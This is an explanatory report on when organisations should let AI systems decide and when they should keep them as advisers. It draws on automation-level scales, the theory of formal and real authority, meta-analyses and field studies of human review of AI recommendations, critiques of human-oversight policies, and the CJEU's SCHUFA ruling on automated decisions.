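# Delegating organisational decisions to AI systems: when to let them decide and when to keep them as advisers

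## Advising, deciding and being answerable

Companies and public bodies use AI systems in many of their choices about staff, customers, suppliers and money. A system advises when it supplies information, a score or a recommendation and a person then makes the choice. This is also called decision support. The system decides when its output takes effect without a person making a separate choice. For example, when a manufacturer needs a new packaging supplier, a program might rank the bids and leave a purchasing manager to pick one, which is advising. The program would be deciding if it picked a bid and issued the contract itself, and the manager might learn of the choice only afterwards.

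Firms use AI for advice much more often than they let it decide, at least in British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) covers 105 financial firms that answered detailed questions from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of these, 80% used AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps with tools such as email, payments or code) for decision support, 46% let agents act within preset rules, and 2% let them start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. Across the wider economy, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI in some form, though it also cites a US Census Bureau survey that put the American figure at only 18% in December 2025.

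### One contract in four stages

The packaging contract goes through four stages. Someone gathers the bids and the bidders' accounts and delivery records. Someone turns this information into a few options and sets out the merits of each. Someone chooses one. Then someone carries out the choice by signing the contract, placing the first order and paying for it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed nearly the same sequence for all kinds of automation, including in cockpits and control rooms. Their four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

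So an AI system can be used at any stage of the packaging contract. It can read forty bids and put the prices and delivery terms in one sheet. It can estimate which bidders are likely to deliver late and cut the forty to three. It can also choose the winner and send the purchase order. A firm might automate the reading and the ordering almost completely but leave the choice to the manager.

For the choice, Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped to devise in the 1970s for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In terms of the packaging contract it runs like this:

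| Level | What the system does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the manager does all the work | None |
| 2 | Lists all the available bids | Advising |
| 3 | Narrows the bids to a few | Advising |
| 4 | Recommends one bid | Advising |
| 5 | Places the order if the manager approves | Advising |
| 6 | Places the order unless the manager vetoes it within a set time | Deciding |
| 7 | Places the order, then tells the manager | Deciding |
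| 8 | Places the order and tells the manager only if she asks | Deciding |
| 9 | Places the order and tells the manager only if its own rules call for it | Deciding |
| 10 | Places the order and takes no account of the manager | Deciding |

The line between advising and deciding falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens until the manager acts. At level 6 the order goes out even if she is on holiday. (Newer schemes grade the authority of AI agents in similar steps, and the law has its own tests for when a decision counts as automated.)

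This distinction is clear on paper, but the results can be identical. A manager at level 5 who approves every order within seconds and a manager at level 6 who never uses her veto will end up with the same suppliers. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised this kind of problem, and held that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They wanted designers to judge a level of automation first by its effect on the performance of the people working with it, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

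### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A manager who approves everything can have formal authority without real authority. Similarly, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

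Their explanation turns on information. In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects that look alike at first, and for each of them at least one project would turn out very badly. Both can study the projects, at a cost. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who has formal authority and knows the facts picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If she does not know them, a blind pick could be a disaster, so she takes whatever an informed agent proposes. The agent proposes his own favourite. Because his aims only partly match hers, it is worth on average a fraction α of B to her. Her expected payoff is therefore

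E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own study.

The middle term covers cases in which the agent has real but not formal authority. Suppose the purchasing manager studies one file in ten (E = 0.1), the AI system finds a bid to propose nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and its proposals are worth on average 80% of what her own best choice would be (α = 0.8). Then, although she signs every contract, the system's proposal settles 81% of them.

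The model also gives a reason why she will probably go on signing. A file that she studies is worth B to her and a file that she signs unread is worth e × α × B, so she gains (1 − eα) × B by studying it. With the numbers above, that is 0.28 of B. She gains less from checking a better adviser: the figure is 0.75 of B with a poor one, where e and α are both 0.5, and about 0.10 with an excellent one, where both are 0.95. She need not be lazy to sign unread, since Aghion and Tirole treat rubber-stamping as the best thing a poorly informed principal can do. Her signature is therefore weak evidence that she chose anything.

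Overload and urgency are among the conditions that push real authority down the hierarchy, even when the boss keeps the formal right to decide. A boss who oversees too many matters has little time to learn about any of them. As an example of urgency, Aghion and Tirole describe company directors who become involved only when the annual report reaches them, when they usually have to accept it. An AI system that produces finished proposals in minutes seems likely to make both conditions worse.

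The comparison between software and a subordinate fails on incentives. Aghion and Tirole found two main benefits in giving a subordinate formal as well as real authority. An agent whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects and is more willing to take the job. Neither benefit obviously applies to a program, which doesn't need authority to motivate it. The case for giving an AI system the formal right to decide has to rest on other grounds, such as speed, cost or the quality of its choices.

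Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements applied the distinction to large language models in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). An older forecasting tool might give the manager a probability of late delivery and leave her to work out what to do, whereas a language model proposes an action and gives plausible reasons for it. Park argues that once this becomes routine, decision support starts to function as "delegated judgement", in which the system that sets the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off.

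Park also considers a third party, the vendor. Companies that sell language models train them towards values such as safety and honesty, a process known as alignment. A customer who rewrites the instructions can change the system's recommendations only within the limits set by that training. Park tested this idea on 20 scenarios with two options each, using versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. These were written scenarios, so the results are evidence about models, not about what has happened inside any firm. But if Park is right, the vendor holds some of the real authority over the manufacturer's packaging contract.

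An AI system's advice can become policy without anyone deciding that it should. In an invented example from *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an essay from the London School of Innovation, a procurement team accepts automated risk scores for its suppliers and later discovers that it hardly ever grants exceptions, because human review is slow.

### Good enough, reversible, answerable

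To delegate is to make this transfer deliberately, giving another person or system authority to decide within stated limits while remaining answerable for the result. A purchasing director who lets a buyer sign contracts up to £50,000 has delegated, and she could set the same limit for an AI system. People arguing over whether she should do so tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the system is good enough, whether anyone can stop or reverse its choices, and who answers for them.

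Testing can settle the first, in principle. An organisation can set a capability threshold, the tested performance a system must reach before it receives a certain authority. The manufacturer might let the system place orders under £10,000 once the suppliers it picked have delivered on time as often as those the human buyers picked. Past tenders are of limited use for this test, because the firm knows how the suppliers it hired performed but can only guess about the ones it turned down. An acceptable error rate can also produce many errors. LSI points out that at high volume a defect rate of 1% can mean hundreds of incidents a day.

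Whether anyone can stop or reverse a system's choice depends mostly on arrangements outside the system, such as whether the contract has a cancellation clause, whether payment leaves the account the same day, and whether a named employee has both the power to halt orders and a reason to look at them. A mediocre system whose orders all wait a week before they bind the firm may be safer to delegate to than an excellent one that pays immediately. Someone must also notice a bad choice before it can be stopped, and monitoring seems to be less common than having a policy. DIGIT reports that in the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

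Accountability is a duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Law, contracts and job descriptions assign it, sometimes badly. If the packaging supplier goes bankrupt in a month, the manager can blame the recommendation, the IT department can blame the vendor, and the vendor can cite its terms of use. The consultant Guy Pearce told Bonderud, in an interview for IBM's website (*AI decision-making*), that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." Park sees a related problem when managers remain responsible for decisions but the vendor controls which recommendations they can get.

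A capability threshold directly addresses only the quality of decisions. A high test score does not provide a cancellation clause or settle who must explain a failure. It helps indirectly with both, because a system that errs less often needs reversing less often, and a director who can produce the test results can better explain why she delegated. But it follows from Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic that each improvement in the system also lowers the return on checking it, so the supervisors of a system that has cleared a high threshold may be worse placed to catch its remaining mistakes.

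### The IBM slogan

The best-known position on delegating decisions to computers is a slogan that reportedly comes from a 1979 internal IBM training course. It holds that because a computer "can never be held accountable", no computer should ever make a management decision.

The evidence for its origin is thin. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected what people know about it in *A computer can never be held accountable*. As far as he could establish, a Twitter user first posted the image online in February 2017 and confirmed that it came from internal training in 1979. The page had turned up among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Another enthusiast, Jonty Wareing, wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched several times and could not find it. The page could still be real, because branch offices apparently often produced material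 that nobody archived. IBM's website now carries the words at the head of Bonderud's article, credited to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but gives no further source. The attribution is plausible, but it rests on one photograph and one person's account of it.

IBM no longer holds to the rule, if it ever did. Bonderud concludes that there is "no hard-and-fast line" and that the answer depends on risk and reward. The same page advertises IBM's software for building AI assistants and agents.

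The slogan is still useful because it is a short argument. Its premise is that a computer cannot be accountable, and its conclusion is that a computer must not make management decisions. The premise looks sound on the definition above, because a program can produce an explanation but has no salary, savings or liberty to lose. But the conclusion follows only if we add a premise that the page leaves out, which is that whoever makes a management decision must also answer for it.

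Ordinary delegation already breaks that rule in part. The purchasing director answers for contracts that her buyer chose, and the company answers to its customers for both of them. A weaker premise would be that someone must answer for every management decision. Under that premise, a computer may decide if a person or a company actually explains the outcome and bears the consequences. The defender of the slogan can reply that a human buyer shares the burden because he knows he could lose his job over a bad contract. On this view, replacing him with a program puts the whole burden on people who did not make the choice and may be unable to explain it.

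The slogan also leaves a gap, because it forbids only letting a computer make the decision. An organisation could obey it to the letter by having a manager sign whatever the system proposes. The manager would keep formal authority and could answer for the contract, but the system would have the real authority. A case in which an AI system decides, and an identifiable person or company then explains the result and pays for it, would count against the slogan. A case in which everyone involved can blame somebody else would support it. A case in which the person who signed had no real chance to choose would suggest that the rule is wrong to focus on who formally decides.

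## What happens when people review an AI system's recommendations

A common safeguard against a faulty AI system is to have a person review its recommendations before they take effect. The reviewer can accept a recommendation or override it by making a different choice. Review improves results when the reviewer changes bad recommendations and leaves good ones alone. In experiments, though, people who review an AI system's answers often end up with worse results than the system would have got alone.

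### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people and an AI system each did a task alone, and how well people did it with the system's help. In more than 95% of the combined set-ups, a person saw the system's input and then made the final decision, so the results are almost entirely about AI systems as advisers.

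The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error rates and quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group beat the other by half a standard deviation.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

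Which of these numbers matters to an organisation depends on its alternative to having a person review the AI's recommendations. If the law or its own policy rules out full automation, the alternative is a person working without AI, and 0.64 is the relevant figure. If it could let the system decide, the loss of 0.23 matters more. That figure overstates the loss a little, because the comparison uses the better of two scores, picked after the experiment. The higher score may partly reflect chance, and an organisation has to choose before it knows which option will do better.

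The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, the person and the AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying an idea and the AI system filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the system each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

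Relative skill made an even bigger difference. When people were better than the AI system at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system by 0.54. One research team had run the same experiment on several tasks, with the same interface and the same kind of participants, and two of its results show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
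|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system and when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the software is wrong about one. The pooled data can't confirm this hypothesis, but the pattern is a problem for anyone who wants human review as a safeguard. Organisations are most tempted to rely on an AI system where it outperforms their staff, which is also where the staff's corrections did the most damage.

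### Do newer systems change the result?

Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI only, using almost entirely new experiments.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
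| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same, and the shortfall against the better performer is, if anything, larger. The estimate of that shortfall is less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests, because few researchers tested the AI system alone. It is based on 171 results from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results also varied very widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts the result at a particular firm.

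In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues delegated work to AI agents built on OpenAI's models, which searched for papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude rechecked other samples of 30 and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers acknowledge that these audits were small. A bigger limitation for this report is that they accepted only peer-reviewed papers. These take months or years to appear, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of late 2026.

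In decision tasks, the generative systems were clearly better than people when each worked alone, while in creation tasks the two were closer. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis suggested the same, but only 3 of its 106 experiments had assigned the parts in advance. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 data, but in the 2026 data they went with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

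Part of the problem may be that the people in these experiments don't get the chance to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 analysis, calls for research on how people learn while working with AI. It also points out that human–AI combinations reliably do well when people and AI judge a case independently and a statistical method merges their answers. That suggests an alternative to ordinary review, in which the person gives her own answer before she sees the system's and a formula combines the two.

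### The arithmetic of overrides

A competent reviewer can make an AI system's decisions worse overall. Suppose a system decides whether to pay each of 100 invoices and gets 90 right. A reviewer overrides 12 of its decisions, correcting four errors but turning eight right decisions into errors. The number of right decisions falls to 90 + 4 − 8 = 86.

In general, let A be the number of decisions that the system got right, n the number of overrides, and c the number of overrides that correct an error. The remaining n − c overrides spoil a right decision. After review the number of right decisions is

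A + c − (n − c) = A + 2c − n.

This is larger than A only if 2c is larger than n. Review therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the example a third of them were. (With more than two options it isn't enough to spot an error, because the reviewer may replace one bad choice with another. The test is then whether overrides repair more decisions than they spoil.)

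The reviewer in the example has real skill. If she had picked 12 decisions at random, she would have hit about one error, and she found four. Her trouble is that there were nine right decisions for every wrong one, so even a modest rate of false alarms swamped her successes. She overrode 40% of the system's errors and about 9% of its right decisions. If she keeps those rates while the system gets better or worse, this happens:

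| System alone, right out of 100 | Errors she corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 80.9 |
| 90 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 86.0 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 90.6 |

She breaks even when the system is right about 82% of the time. Above that, every improvement in the system raises the standard she has to meet. To break even with a system that is right 99% of the time, she would have to be 99 times as likely to override an error as to override a right decision. Her override rates wouldn't stay fixed in practice. She might learn to override a good system less often, or the remaining errors might be harder to spot. But the table plausibly explains why reviewers in the experiments improved the results of weak systems and worsened those of strong ones.

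Reviewers can also override too little if they have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the example, a reviewer with complete automation bias overrides nothing and leaves the total at 90, which is better than the diligent reviewer's 86. Compared with letting the system decide, she costs her salary and doesn't change accuracy. She does harm indirectly, because ten errors go through while her colleagues believe that somebody has checked the decisions.

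In practice, people sometimes rely too much on AI recommendations and sometimes too little. Vaccaro and colleagues mention research on people who follow AI suggestions without looking further and on people who ignore them because they dislike automation. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites studies in which people gave AI predictions too little weight in radiology and fact-checking, and others in which judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations. In the hotel-review experiment, accuracy fell from 73% for the software alone to 69% when people reviewed its answers, so their changes must have introduced about four more errors per hundred decisions than they corrected.

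Errors are rarely equally bad, but counting right and wrong decisions treats them as if they were. Suppose that paying a fraudulent invoice costs the firm £10,000 and refusing a genuine one costs £1,000 in late fees and other expenses. Suppose also that all 12 overrides stopped payments that the system had approved. The four correct overrides save £40,000 and the eight mistaken ones cost £8,000. The firm is £32,000 better off, even though the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86.

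If each correct override saves S and each mistaken one costs K, review pays when c × S is greater than (n − c) × K. This means that the share of correct overrides has to exceed

K / (S + K).

If the two costs are equal, this gives the one-half rule. For an override that stops a payment, the share has to exceed 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%. For an override that releases a payment the system had refused, the costs swap places and the share has to exceed about 91%. A firm could reasonably let reviewers stop payments on a suspicion but require strong evidence before they release one. A full rule would also count the cost of the reviewer's time.

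### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Defenders of human review can reasonably reply that a reviewer may know things the system doesn't. A purchasing manager, for example, may have heard that the top-ranked packaging supplier is about to lose its main factory. Laboratory experiments can easily miss this advantage because the participant and the software often work from the same picture or paragraph. Managers in real firms meet applicants, infer things that a CV doesn't state and know what the job is like.

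Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who could overrule an algorithm's scores of job applicants. They obtained records from 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had adopted an online test of skills, personality and job fit, and an algorithm scored each applicant's answers green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their human-resources managers to use the scores but let them hire whomever they liked. After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

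The study relies on a small model of why a manager would overrule the test. A manager values each applicant at

(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken theory about what makes a good worker, and k is the weight that b gets. The manager sees b and has a rough private impression of a. Managers will overrule the test more often if their private impressions are accurate, and also if k is large. But accurate impressions lead to better hires, and a large k leads to worse ones. So although nobody can observe what a manager knows, it is possible to check whether the managers who make more exceptions end up with better workers.

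Managers who overrode the recommendations more often made worse hires. Hoffman and her colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. They measured quality mainly by how long workers stayed, which mattered a great deal to these firms because half of the workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The average manager made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. Hoffman and her colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

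A second comparison comes closer to testing whether individual overrides were right. It uses applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired at the same place in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, though that estimate is imprecise. If the managers had been acting mostly on good private information, their picks should have stayed longer than the people they rejected.

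Hoffman and colleagues saw no sign that the managers' exceptions raised output per hour, for which they had figures on about a quarter of the hires. This evidence does not support the idea that the managers were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers.

Introducing the test lengthened the average worker's stay by about 25%, even though managers were free to ignore it. The gain was much smaller at locations where managers made many exceptions. As in the laboratory, managers with the test did better than managers without it, and would probably have done better still by following it more closely.

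The overrides were not randomised, and the records show who took a job but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would therefore appear to have overruled the test. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. The data also can't separate prejudice from honest mistakes. Exceptions did badly on average, but some may still have been good, because some managers may know something useful. The best number of exceptions may therefore not be zero, and a firm could cap them without banning them.

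The finding may not hold for every decision. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals picked up valuable information that CVs and other numerical measures did not capture. Private impressions are probably worth more when choosing a packaging supplier or a head of sales than when hiring for data entry, but less than when reviewing scientific proposals. Managers who claim to have private information are therefore sometimes right, but a firm shouldn't take the claim on trust, because the managers in these 15 firms presumably also thought they had good reasons.

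### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel studied a different arrangement, in which an AI system collected the information and people made the decision. This automated the first of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages and left the third to people. Between March and June 2025, the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide. Every applicant who completed the interview then took a standard test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter reviewed the material and decided whether to make an offer.

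The recruiters themselves were pessimistic. Asked to forecast the results, 48% expected lower retention among applicants whom the AI agent had interviewed, and only 13% expected it to be higher. In fact:

- 9.73% of applicants in the AI group received an offer, against 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%.
- Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start a job.
- They were 17% more likely to start and stay for at least a month.

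Much of the difference in starts and retention comes from the extra offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. This is notable because a firm that simply lowered its standards would expect its new hires to do worse. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the extra hires brought no decline in productivity, and they attribute the improvement to consistency. When many recruiters interview thousands of people, differences between the interviewers add noise to the results. The AI agent's interviews varied less but still adapted to each applicant.

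The recruiters gave higher marks to interviews by the AI voice agent than to their own, but when they decided on offers they put less weight on those marks and more on the language test. They seem to have adjusted to a new source of information, perhaps because they hadn't been in the conversation. The agent also made no recommendation that they could accept or override, so the usual form of automation bias could not arise.

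This fits the evidence that dividing a task works better than having a person check a complete answer. The experiment is also evidence that an AI system can gather information for a human decision. But it had no group in which software made the offers, so it can't show whether the recruiters' final judgement added anything or whether the decision should stay human. A month is also a short time in which to judge a hire, even in an industry with very high turnover.

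The AI-led interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI system, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one of their own. Jabarian and Henkel registered the study in advance and the company had no part in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

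### Business advice in Kenya

Small-business owners face more open-ended problems than recruiters, who decide the same kind of case hundreds of times, and they have no one to tell them which advice was right. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice with 640 such owners in Kenya, whose businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. According to Columbia Business School, half of them could put questions to an AI assistant through WhatsApp, the other half received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization, and the researchers tracked revenues and profits for about two and a half months. The assistant ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

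On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But it made owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for a gap between the two groups, of over a fifth of a standard deviation, is stronger than the evidence that the better-performing group gained.

Otis and colleagues found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions or got better answers. The groups seem to have differed in which suggestions they put into practice. If an assistant suggests a price cut, a new menu and an advertising campaign to a struggling café owner, she still has to do the hardest part, which is working out which of these suits her café. This supports Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that skill at a task includes knowing which advice to ignore.

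The trial is evidence against the idea that advice is harmless as long as a person stays in control. The weaker owners had full control and still appear to have lost money. The trial doesn't show whether they should have let the assistant decide, because nobody tested that and a list of suggestions doesn't contain a decision.

### Green on oversight that reassures

Rules that require human review may achieve less than intended if people are often poor reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job. The evidence he reviews suggests that people mostly can't, and that their overrides often make decisions worse.

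His more original argument is about what such policies do when the oversight fails. An agency that wants to buy a controversial system, say one that scores families for risk of child abuse, can answer its critics by promising that a caseworker will always have the last word. The promise creates what Green calls a "false sense of security". It makes the purchase look legitimate without fixing anything that is wrong with the system. When the system later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can point to the caseworker who approved the decision. (Whether a vendor can itself be liable is at issue in a lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants.)

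The experiments support part of this. People did make strong systems worse on average, and the hiring managers' exceptions mostly backfired. But the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. In the bird experiment, people raised the software's accuracy from 73% to 90%, and Green himself reports that child-welfare staff caught many of the errors in one system's scores. Reviewers can help when they are good at the task or have information that the software lacks, but a policy that requires review everywhere applies even when neither is true.

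There is less evidence on whether review makes people accept systems they otherwise wouldn't. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a literature review on recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed their rejection by an AI system. This could be reasonable, since a manager might catch an unfair rejection and people may value being heard. But if applicants react well to a reviewer whether or not she improves the decisions, an organisation can earn their goodwill with a reviewer who changes nothing, which is what Green worries about.

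If reviewers make a system less accurate, removing them and letting it decide makes sense only if the system is good enough to use at all. The hotel-review software was more accurate than the people who used it, but it was still wrong about more than a quarter of the reviews. A welfare office with a system like that should question whether to use it at all, not just whether to keep the reviewers. Green instead proposes earlier scrutiny. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works, and submit both to public review.

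### Elish's moral crumple zone

Green's worry about blame has a well-known precedent in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator. The operators relied on misleading readings, concluded that there was too much water, and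 switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, although it also found systemic problems at the plant.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the blame stopped with them, even though the plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and the designers had built a control room that hid information the operators needed. The accident is also a case of human review in which the operators overrode an automatic safety system that was working correctly. This is an argument for trusting the machine, but the operators overrode it because of the information the plant gave them, which is a reason not to blame them for doing so.

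Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens, and none of the experiments above measured who got the blame. The idea also doesn't fit every reviewer. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had the time and authority to choose for themselves, and their choices were on average worse than the test's. It would be fair to hold them responsible for those hires, but much less fair to blame a clerk who has 30 seconds per case and no access to the underlying file.

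A conscientious reviewer can drift from judging recommendations to merely signing them off, since by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning a better system gives her less reason to check. When she misses a rare error, the record shows that she approved it, and her employer can say that she had every opportunity to stop it. Fear of blame may also push her towards automation bias, because approving is safer for her if she expects more trouble for a mistaken override than for a mistaken approval.

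Organisations can test whether their reviewers improve on the system's recommendations, even though they can't see how most rejected suppliers or applicants would have turned out. Hoffman and colleagues followed applicants whom managers first passed over but the firm later hired, and compared managers who often overruled the hiring test with those who rarely did, using only records that many firms already keep. A firm with enough cases could also let a random sample of the system's recommendations stand without review, at least where errors would do little harm and could be reversed, and compare the results with those of reviewed recommendations.

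## When the law counts a score as a decision

A reviewer who signs whatever a system proposes also creates a legal problem. Several laws give people extra rights when software makes an important decision about them without real human involvement, so a court may have to work out whether the reviewer or the software made the decision, even though the reviewer signed it. These laws protect individuals, such as borrowers and job applicants, so a packaging company that lost a contract couldn't normally rely on them. Company law separately limits what directors may delegate.

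### A refused loan in Germany

The leading European case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that sells assessments of creditworthiness. A SCHUFA score is an estimate of how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ's score was 85.96%, according to the trade site PPC Land.

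OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, because these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

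The question arose under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
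- The person has explicitly consented.

The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody has objected. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The word "solely" seemed to let everyone off. SCHUFA produced a number but refused no loans, and the bank refused loans but could say that the number was only one input. The CJEU closed this route on 7 December 2023. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in case C-634/21 tested the score itself against each part of Article 22:

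1. *Was it a decision?* The GDPR does not define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. *Was it solely automated?* Software had produced the score from personal data, and nobody disputed this.
3. *Did it affect her significantly?* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a bank loan, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

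The court therefore held that a credit agency's score is "automated individual decision-making" if the company that receives it "draws strongly on that probability value to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship". This test treats the agency's calculation as the decision, rather than the bank's later refusal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank kept formal authority over the loan, but the court placed the legal duties on the agency, which had much of the real authority.

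The court's main practical reason was that OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its method. The bank might have such a duty but could not fulfil it, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The judgment therefore does not make every credit score a decision. If a bank gave the same score little weight, it would count only as advice. SCHUFA's legal position thus depends partly on what its customers do, which it may be unable to see or control.

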